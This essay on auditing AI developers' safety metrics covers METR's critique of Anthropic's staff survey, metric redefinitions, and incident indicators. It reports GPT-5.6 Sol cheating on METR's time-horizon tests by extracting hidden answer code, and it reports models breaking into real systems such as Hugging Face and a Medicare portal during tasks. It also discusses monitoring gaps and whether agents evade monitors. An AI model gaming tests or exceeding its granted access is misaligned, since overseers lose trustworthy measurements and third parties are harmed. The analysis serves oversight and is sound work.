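METR objected mainly to the survey's answer options. The lowest available probability was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so staff who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as staff who put it at 49%. For a catastrophic risk, a board would mostly want to know that difference. METR also doubted that the staff could judge the model accurately at all, given what it had learned from its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity.

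The survey's framing may have led people to give low answers. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule ASL-4, a higher safety level, in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR classed both the framing and the small sample as minor issues. If 5% of Anthropic's researchers had believed that the model met the threshold, the discovery formula gives a 44% chance that a random group of 16 would have included none of them. Anthropic's group was not random, because it had deliberately mixed people from different roles.

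Five of the 16 had at first chosen something other than the lowest probability. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, the technical document it publishes with a new model, but its risk report gave only the final result. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to these five and concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the messages. Following up only with people who gave the unwelcome answer is a problem even when done politely, because it can move the total in only one direction.

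One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a negative in its published result. The number of negative answers attributed to the same 16 people therefore rose from 11 at first to 15 after the follow-up, and then to 16 in the published report. METR proposed the more accurate wording that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

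METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the evidence in the original report. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of public accounts, since a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it.

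METR wrote two versions of its review. The original judged the report as it stood on 27 April 2026. The updated version dropped two objections because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the tooling improvements as "modest", as the survey question had. These corrections would make the count accurate but would not change the answer options, the framing or the number of people asked. METR reached the same verdict on the evidence in both versions.

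METR learned about the missing answer from Anthropic, in correspondence. METR lists the survey's questions and details of the follow-ups among the materials it received, but not the 16 individual answers. Auditors call this inquiry, and it worked because Anthropic was candid. Anyone with the original answers, including the messages, could have recounted them in an afternoon without relying on that candour. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing.

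### Which AI figures a reviewer can recompute

A reviewer could recompute many of the other figures on an AI developer's safety dashboard, but the access needed would vary widely between figures. The requirements below are estimates.

| Figure | Records and access | Computing and staff | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | Saved transcripts, grading code, the exact model version | Little to regrade the transcripts, possibly a great deal to rerun the test | The score that counts as dangerous |
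| Security findings closed | Ticket history, code changes, a system to attack again | Little computing, but a skilled tester | How serious each finding was |
| Share of agent activity monitored | The monitor's log and a separate count of all activity | Little, if the separate count exists | Which activity belongs in the total |
| Staff survey | The questions and every individual answer | Almost none | The answers |
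| Overall risk rating | The evidence and reasoning behind it | Almost none | The rating itself |

A reviewer can check an evaluation score by regrading the saved transcripts, which takes fairly little work, or by rerunning the whole test, which requires access to the same version of the model with the same tools and time limits. Regrading catches arithmetic and marking errors, but only a rerun can show that the developer gave the model too little time or kept the best of several attempts.

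Small errors in published scores are common enough that Anthropic lists its corrections at the front of its system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 corrects one result from 70.7% to 70.6%. In another correction, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) said it had described a change to the grading of one test that it had not yet applied in the runs behind the published scores. A reviewer who followed the published method could have obtained a different score from the same transcripts, and the sixth step would have led to the cause.

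Reviewers also need to know which version of a measure they are recomputing. Anthropic reworded its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication because readers could have confused the company's own version of ECI, an index of model capability, with the public one.

Models also give different answers on different runs, so a repeated test will rarely match the original result exactly. A score of 0.613 against a threshold of 0.6 might fall below the threshold on a second run. A reviewer would need several runs to see how widely the scores vary. Repeating the test cannot show that 0.6 was the right threshold, because Anthropic set it according to the judgement of the person who designed the tests.

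**Closed findings.** This is probably the easiest figure to recompute, because the reviewer can repeat the attack. According to rud.is (2026), a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. A reviewer should retest every finding marked as patched when there are this few. If there were thousands, it would be reasonable to start with a random 59 and all of the most serious ones.

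**Monitoring coverage.** To recompute the share of agent activity that is monitored, a reviewer needs a count of all agent activity. The monitor's log contains only the activity that was monitored, so the count must come from somewhere else, such as billing records or the computers that run the models. The claim must also be precise enough to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company expanded its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the event, to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, but "most" could mean 51% or 99%.

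Even a precise coverage figure needs a second figure for the share of covered activity that is examined. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings in August 2026 all happened in a part of its operations where monitoring sampled 0.2% of activity. A dashboard could truthfully list that part of the company as monitored, but if the sampling was random, the sample would have had only an 18% chance of including any of 100 harmful sessions.

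Another gap at Anthropic shows why reviewers should check that records are complete before sampling them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. A reviewer who recomputed the filters' success rate from their logs could have matched the reported figure and missed the gap, because the unfiltered exchanges were not in the logs.

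Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message the contractors had sent, using the raw transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in a sample of 30 can rule out a misuse rate above roughly 10% among the 378, but not a much lower rate.

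Everything else depends on what Sonnet 5 failed to flag, but random sampling could not have replaced its screening. If ten of the 133 million exchanges had been dangerous, people would have had to read about 34 million at random for a 95% chance of finding one. For faults this rare, the practical approach is to screen everything automatically and test the screen by planting known dangerous examples.

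A rating that rests on judgement cannot be recomputed from records. In August, for example, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. A reviewer can check the facts behind such a rating, and can ask several qualified people to rate the same evidence separately before they see the company's answer.

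Developers could also rely less on opinions. METR suggested that Anthropic track how efficiently its algorithms use computing power over time, and how much it spends on the inputs to AI research. Both figures could be recomputed, unlike a researcher's impression of a model.

### A correct figure for the wrong measure

Recomputing a figure cannot show that a company chose the right thing to measure. For example, the computer system that was available 99.6% of the time could still fail at the busiest hours.

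Besides the miscount, Anthropic's survey had the same weakness. The staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and the company used their answers to argue that the model could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically well before that point. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, progress could become dangerously fast. All 16 staff could have answered "no" with good reason, and a reviewer could have confirmed every answer, without establishing whether progress was about to become that fast.

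A reviewer can guard against this by asking, before the first step, what decision the figure is meant to support. For the survey, the decision was whether Anthropic needed stronger protections, and the figure that mattered was how much faster its research was already going. The survey did collect estimates of this from staff, who put their own productivity gain from the model at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

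## How is a change in what a metric counts found?

A reviewer finds a change in what a metric counts by comparing its present definition with earlier ones, then recalculating the figure under the old definition. Recalculating it only under the present definition won't reveal the change. If a team loosened its definition last quarter, the result will match the reported figure and the improvement will look real.

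### The register and the parallel run

The test needs a register of definitions, a dated list of what each figure on the dashboard includes, what it leaves out, and which thresholds separate the colours. Exclusions and thresholds need their own entries because a manager can change either without changing the label on the dashboard. When someone changes an entry, the register keeps the old wording and records the date, the reason, and who proposed and approved the change. Someone outside the team that the metric scores should maintain the register.

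Most companies will have no such register when a reviewer first asks for one. The reviewer can rebuild much of it from old board papers, their footnotes and the saved versions of the queries behind the dashboard. A saved query is better evidence than the written description because it produced the reported number.

A change may need two dates, one for its internal release and one for its publication. Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety policy has an entry for 24 March 2026 on new rules for staff who report breaches of that policy, but the company had already released those rules internally in February. A reviewer who had only the March date would apply the old rules to a period when staff were already using the new ones.

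When a definition changes, the company should run the old and new versions side by side on the same records, ideally for two or three reporting periods. The gap between the two results is the effect of the new definition. The company should also recalculate past values under the new definition so that the whole trend is measured the same way. The UK government could similarly check its explanation for the rise in red projects by publishing the share rated red among only those projects that were in the portfolio in both years.

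Finally, the reviewer asks who proposed the change and what colour the metric would otherwise have shown.

### Twenty-five findings become moderate

Suppose an AI company aims to close 90% of severe security findings on time. In the second quarter it had 100 severe findings and closed 70 on time, so the score is 70% and the dashboard should be red. A manager then reclassifies 25 of the 30 late findings as moderate. The score becomes 70 out of 75, or 93%, and the dashboard turns green, although the change fixed nothing. The 25 findings may also disappear from the overdue list. If the deadline is 30 days for a severe finding and 90 for a moderate one, a finding that has been open for 45 days is no longer late once reclassified.

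The company had 100 severe findings in the first quarter too and closed 72 of them on time. Suppose the new grading would have moved 20 of that quarter's 28 late findings to moderate.

| Definition of severe | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 72 of 100 (72%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| New | 72 of 80 (90%) | 70 of 75 (93%) |

A parallel run shows the board that performance hardly changed under either definition. Without it, the board would see 72% followed by 93% and might credit the security team with an improvement. The restated first quarter also shows that the target has become much easier to meet, because a quarter that was well into the red would now narrowly pass.

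The manager may still be right about the 25 findings, since engineers usually fix the worst problems first and the late ones could well be less serious. But if seriousness had nothing to do with lateness, a fair regrading of 25 findings would include about 17 or 18 that were closed on time and 7 or 8 late ones, and the score would stay near 70%. The probability that all 25 would be late ones by chance is less than one in a billion billion. So the manager either regraded them for a reason connected with lateness or chose them because they were late.

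A blind regrading can distinguish these explanations. The reviewer takes a sample of all 100 findings, removes the dates and existing grades, and asks a qualified tester to grade each one. If the tester also grades most of the manager's 25 as moderate, and few of the others, the result supports the manager's grading. If the tester finds as many moderate findings among those closed on time, the manager applied the new standard only where it helped.

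### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. A London team in its Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits, had placed the bets. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the office's trading had breached the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012.

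One of those limits applied to value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the 95% level, losses should exceed the VaR on about one trading day in 20. In January the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit. At the end of the month the bank's Model Review Group approved a new VaR model that the office itself had developed. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach ended.

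The office had a reasonable argument for the change, because its analysts believed that the old model overstated the risk. But the subcommittee concluded that the office had rushed to adopt the new one while it was in breach, and that the lower figure had allowed it to take on substantially more risk. The bank later found that the new model relied on error-prone manual data entry and had mistakes in its formulas. On 10 May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Investors had seen the lower figure in April without being told that the model had changed.

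A parallel run would have given JPMorgan's managers no new information, because they already knew both figures. They had less excuse for ignoring the other two facts, that the proposal came from the office whose trading the limit restrained and that the metric would have been red without the change. A separate group approved the model, so a reviewer who checked only for a signature would have found no problem.

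The limit also needed review, because if a new model halves the measured risk of the same portfolio and the limit stays the same, traders can take roughly twice the risk before they reach it. Managers may decide they want this because the old model was too cautious, but they should approve it as an increase in the limit.

### Three time horizons for one model

In JPMorgan's case, somebody changed the model. An AI figure can vary just as much depending on which definition is used, even when the developer has changed nothing, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

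METR was measuring the model's time horizon. It takes tasks for which it has an estimate of how long a person needs, and works out how the model's chance of success changes with that length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is human working time, not how long the model can run. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

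GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The model's test result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

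| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR discarded the four cheating attempts, the rate would be 50%, but based on six attempts instead of ten. In the real test, discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

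Transformer put the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, and the highest, 270 hours, at nearly seven working weeks. If a developer's safety framework set a hypothetical red threshold at 40 hours, the scoring rule would determine whether the status was red. A developer that wanted to appear safe would prefer the lower estimate, though the higher one might help it sell the model.

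The right rule depends on the purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants software written properly. But it could understate the danger a model poses, because a model that can extract hidden answers from its test environment has shown a skill that matters for security, even if the task was meant to measure a different one.

METR published all three figures and described none of them as a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Publishing the alternatives stops anyone from choosing the rule privately. Here it also showed that the test could no longer support the decision by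 itself.

### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Many of a developer's ratings use thresholds from its safety framework, so a change to the framework can change a rating even when the model stays the same. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and described it as a comprehensive rewrite.

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic set capability levels and the safeguards that a model at each level would need. It also implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares the old and new versions and finds that Anthropic dropped the language about pausing. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models had been a commitment for a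 later level, but became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also removed references to radiological and nuclear risks without explanation.

Anthropic also replaced its two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research with one. The lower threshold had been a model able to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic, and at that level the company had promised to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The higher threshold had been a model that dramatically accelerated progress, which Anthropic spelled out as one that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.0 uses that definition as its only threshold, and Anthropic no longer promises to make the affirmative case.

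A reviewer should examine this change most closely. The old threshold was the level of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. Anthropic published that result and removed the threshold in the same month. It did not need the new threshold to avoid a red rating for this model, since it had already concluded from its staff survey that the model fell short of the old one. A later model might well have crossed the old threshold.

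Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had described the strongest of their security standards as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but rejected this because it would undermine the policy's intent.

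Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict threshold could therefore itself produce false greens. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

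He is right about the text, but the exception became broader over time. According to Williams and Freund, the original 2023 version allowed weaker safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, released in October 2024, allowed them whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the commitment to pause was binding. A register with a separate entry for exceptions would have shown the weakening 16 months before the rewrite.

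The critics Williams and Freund think Anthropic has become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a report admitting to such risks would attract far less attention than a pause, and that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic still sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact, and outside review of its Risk Reports is required only under narrow conditions. The critics add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

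Even so, they came to view the rewrite more favourably as they studied it. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. The new policy also requires Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

Anthropic was much more open than JPMorgan had been. It announced the change, gave its reasons and left the old text available for comparison. Openness makes a relaxed standard easier to find, but doesn't make it stricter. Anthropic proposed the change, approved it and benefits from it.

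### Telling an improvement from a convenient redefinition

Timing is usually the first clue. METR had a standard rule for cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not have chosen the rule to suit the result. JPMorgan, by contrast, changed its model during a breach. Bad timing is only a reason to look more closely, because people often don't notice that a metric is faulty until it gives a result they don't believe.

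A stronger test is whether the new definition fits the facts better. For VaR, a bank can apply both models to past data and count the days on which losses exceeded each estimate. At the 95% level, that should happen on about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. If it happened on 4 days with the old model and 13 with the new one, the old model really was too cautious, but if it happened on 40 with the new one, the new model understates the risk. A security team can similarly check its severity grades by looking at whether attackers or testers later did serious damage through findings graded as moderate.

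A reviewer can also look for a pattern in a long register. Suppose a department has changed its definitions nine times in two years, and every change raised its score. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. Some imbalance is normal, because even honest managers are quicker to question a metric that makes them look bad, but they should occasionally adopt a change that lowers their score.

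The team's reaction to a parallel run is also useful evidence. A team that believes in its new definition loses little by showing the old figure beside the new one for a few quarters. If the team objects, the reviewer should ask why, since the work of adding one line to a dashboard is seldom the real reason.

### When the metric changes with every model

Frontier AI developers have to replace many of their tests because new models become too capable for them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for one set of Anthropic's research tasks. If a developer runs one of these old tests beside its replacement, the old test will give nearly the same result for every new model, so the comparison will be of little use. Slower studies can be out of date before they finish. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, but says that more powerful models are available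 before such studies end.

The best substitute for a long parallel run is for the developer to give a new test to its previous model as well as its new one. If the previous model scored 90% on the old test and scores 40% on the new test, readers know that the same drop between two reports reflects a harder test rather than a weaker model. The comparison becomes less reliable over several generations, because the tests may measure different skills. The developer also has to keep its old models working, with the tools they used at the time.

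Changes in scoring rules are much easier to check if the developer has saved its transcripts, because it can score the same attempts under both rules without running the model again. This comparison is worth making even when the definition hasn't changed, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR's rule on cheating was already in place, so a register would have contained no new entry, but the rule began to matter far more once a model cheated so often. A reviewer should therefore ask for any figure close to a threshold to be recalculated under at least one other reasonable definition.

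Safety frameworks are changing quickly too. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023. Version 3.0 is dated 24 February 2026, and four more versions followed by 8 July, about one every five weeks. Some of these revisions may be minor, but two consecutive Risk Reports could easily fall under different versions. Each report should identify the version it uses and state whether any rating would have been different under the version used for the previous report.

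The test would work best on metrics whose definitions do not need to change with each model, such as overdue security findings and the share of agent activity that someone monitors. If one of these definitions changes in the same month as a new release, the developer cannot justify the change by pointing to the new model. A board could require that if such a metric is red when a change is proposed, it stays red until someone whose performance it does not measure has seen the results under both definitions and approved the new one.

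## What does it mean when leading and lagging indicators disagree?

If a leading indicator gets worse while the incident record stays clean, a board should usually give more weight to the leading indicator, because a company with failing controls can go years without a serious incident. If incidents rise while the leading indicators stay green, either the controls don't work or the company is measuring the wrong conditions.

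Suppose an AI developer's overdue security findings triple in a year, but it knows of no break-ins. The lack of known break-ins is reassuring to the extent that the developer would have had, and noticed, break-ins if its security had been failing.

### How little a clean record proves

The discovery sampling formula can also be solved for the incident rate. If *n* independent trials pass without an incident, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 5%, which is close to 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a developer that runs 100,000 agent sessions would have about 1,000 incidents.

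The bound assumes that the developer notices every incident. If it notices only a share *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*), so a developer that notices a fifth of its incidents could see none in 300 trials and still have a true rate of 5%. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If one model does the same task 300 times and a single flaw would affect every attempt, the 300 sessions are closer to one independent trial than to 300.

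Disaster risk is often counted by the year, and few companies have many years to count. A sound chemical plant might have a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, and a decayed one a 5% chance. Suppose a director can't tell which kind she oversees and puts the chance of decay at 50%. A year without a disaster should lower that only to 49%, because even the decayed plant avoids disaster in 95% of years. Ten such years would lower it to 38%.

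Now suppose that overdue inspections exceed their limit at 80% of decayed plants and 10% of sound ones. If the director's plant is over the limit, the chance of decay rises from 50% to 89%, and a clean year lowers it only to 88%. These numbers are invented, but a clean year will have little effect on the estimate whenever disasters are rare at both kinds of plant.

### Pairing each outcome with a condition

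*Developing process safety indicators* (2006) recommends "dual assurance", meaning one leading and one lagging indicator for each important control. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), produced the guide with the Chemical Industries Association.

To choose its indicators, a company starts with something that could go wrong, such as a tank failing because a part has worn out. The control against this is planned inspection and maintenance. The company then defines success as no safety-critical equipment failing through wear. The lagging indicator is the number of such failures, including those that hurt nobody, and the leading indicator is the share of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule.

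Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers are told about a deviation. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set the tolerance, and someone to follow up every deviation. The guide suggests turning a company-wide indicator red if any one site is red for the same control, so that a bad site isn't hidden in an average.

According to HSE's guide, if the leading indicators are on target but the lagging one is poor, the control is probably ineffective. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory, HSE thinks the company is probably measuring the wrong thing. For example, it may be tracking how many staff have completed induction training when safety depends on their competence in a particular process.

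That second explanation is risky for rare disasters, because a company can use it to dismiss a real warning. Before accepting it, a reviewer should estimate how many lagging events a failed control would have caused. If broken maintenance would cause about three equipment failures a quarter, only 5% of quarters would have none, so after a clean quarter the leading indicator may well be the wrong one. If broken maintenance would cause one failure in ten years, about 98% of quarters would be clean anyway. Near misses and small failures happen more often, so counting them makes the pair of indicators much more useful. HSE warns that chance often decides whether a failure turns out minor or catastrophic.

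### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated, and its report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists process safety metrics among the key issues.

On the board's recommendation, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety at its five US refineries. Personal safety covers accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time, while process safety covers the leaks, excess pressure and corrosion that can cause fires and explosions. A refinery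 can reduce falls without inspecting its pressure vessels, so the injury rate was a lagging indicator of personal safety, not process safety.

A better pair of indicators would have been leaks and fires (lagging) and the upkeep of the equipment that prevents them (leading). Baker and colleagues found that BP's management system did not ensure timely compliance with its own standards on equipment inspections, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices. Compliance in each area could have been a leading indicator. However, their panel assessed BP in 2006, after the explosion, and its remit excluded the accident's root causes, so its findings cannot show that these measures would have predicted the explosion.

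The lagging record at Texas City also showed problems, since the refinery had two other fatal incidents in 2004. An injury rate can keep improving in a year with fatal incidents because minor injuries far outnumber deaths.

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also used injury rates to decide where to send inspectors. It made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite the refinery's history of fatal accidents, a CSB investigator said in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. OSHA's enforcement director told a newspaper that the agency had tried hard to direct its resources where they were needed, CBS News reported. Because BP and OSHA both relied on injury rates, the lack of OSHA inspections was not independent evidence that the refinery was safe.

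### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, measurements of the right hazard were available, but they stayed below the official limit. In March 2002 the owner, FirstEnergy, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the reactor vessel's head, a steel cap six inches thick. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) missed the damage.

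The NRC rated plants green, white, yellow or red, based on its own inspections and on indicators that the owners reported. Davis-Besse received only green ratings from when the system began in April 2000 until the corrosion was discovered. The NRC's inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. According to a preliminary and very uncertain NRC estimate, the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed.

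One of the official indicators measured how much coolant was leaking. Until mid-1998, untraced leaks totalled about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. The rate then rose as high as 0.8, mainly because of a faulty valve, which FirstEnergy repaired in 1999. Afterwards it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25. This was at least two and a half times the old level, but the limit was one gallon a minute, so the NRC did not pursue it aggressively. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the cavity had been 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

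A leak this small would have been hard to identify from the leak rate alone, but there were other signs. Boric acid was collecting on the air coolers in the reactor building. The coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times in four years, and the filters also contained rust. FirstEnergy responded by making cooler cleaning part of routine maintenance.

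The NRC's inspectors knew about these signs but did not understand what they meant. The new rating system then made it less likely that a specialist would hear of them, because inspection reports could cover only issues of more than minor significance. The NRC also gave less attention to plants it considered good performers, so each green rating reduced the scrutiny that might have overturned it. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons from the incident, reports that a task force concluded the incident was preventable.

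A written rule could have forced an inquiry while the leak rate was still within its limit. For example, the NRC could have required an explanation whenever the rate stayed at twice its old level for three months, or whenever a repair crew had to do the same unplanned job more than a few times. GAO recommended that the NRC develop a method for spotting early signs of decline. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in managing plants. GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to analyse data, not manage plants.

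The same rating system worked better at Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, where indicators and inspection findings showed that performance was declining. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) called this the system "at its best", even though the group considered the NRC's oversight ineffective overall. Davis-Besse is therefore a reason to distrust fixed limits and unexplained workarounds, rather than leading indicators in general.

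### AI incidents that surface months later

AI developers have an extra problem with lagging indicators, because they may not know that an incident has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. The incident came to light only in August. In July, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

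On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In one case, a research model that could not reach its fictional target reportedly scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the system was real, according to the AI Incident Database. Anthropic may have known about the breaches for part of the time between April and July, since that period includes any investigation before the disclosure. Until it knew, a dashboard showing no such breaches would have been an honest account of known incidents but would have understated the actual number.

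Late discovery can also create a false trend. In this invented example, a developer has three incidents every month and discovers one after a month, another after two months and the last after three.

| Month of the incidents | Known at end of June | Known at end of July | Known at end of August | Known at end of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| May | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| June | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

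At the end of June, the board would see incidents fall from two to one to zero, although the true rate had not changed. If each new dashboard covered only the latest three months, it would show the same improvement every time. Insurers face this problem with claims that arrive late, and use tables like this one to estimate how many are still to come.

A developer can avoid the false trend by recording when each incident happened and when someone discovered it, updating the figures for past months, and marking recent months as provisional. It should also report the typical delay between occurrence and discovery, because a falling incident count is much less reassuring if discovery is taking longer.

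Counts that cover several developers also depend on what each one publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, released in May 2026, is a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. For this report, METR collected 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

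Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and the other 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may publish more detail than other developers, so the count doesn't show that its models misbehave most. Ranking developers by this count would favour those that disclose least. The 44 incidents are also a selection, since METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations and included only the most interesting. Nobody can calculate a rate from the incidents without knowing how many sessions they came from.

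METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. That is encouraging, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the list of incidents. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

### Pairs an AI developer could use

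The pairs below apply HSE's method to an AI developer. The thresholds are proposals to start from, and no developer has tested them.

| Outcome to count | Condition that should change first | Disagreement that opens an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that reach systems outside their task | Share of test environments that a tester tried and failed to escape from before use | Any high-risk environment goes untested, even if no agent is known to have escaped |
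| Harmful requests that get past the filters | Share of planted harmful requests stopped in the weakest language | The share drops by five percentage points while known misuse stays flat |
| Break-ins through a weakness the developer already knew about | Severe findings past their original deadline | The number doubles in a quarter with no known break-in |
| Harmful agent actions of any kind | Share of planted incidents that monitoring finds within a day | The share drops below 80% while the incident count is falling or zero |

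Planted incidents are especially useful because they give an estimate of *d*, the share of incidents the developer would notice. If security staff stage 50 harmful actions by agents and the monitors catch 10, *d* is about a fifth, and 300 clean sessions are consistent with an incident rate as high as 5%. Real incidents may be harder to catch than staged ones, so the true bound could be higher.

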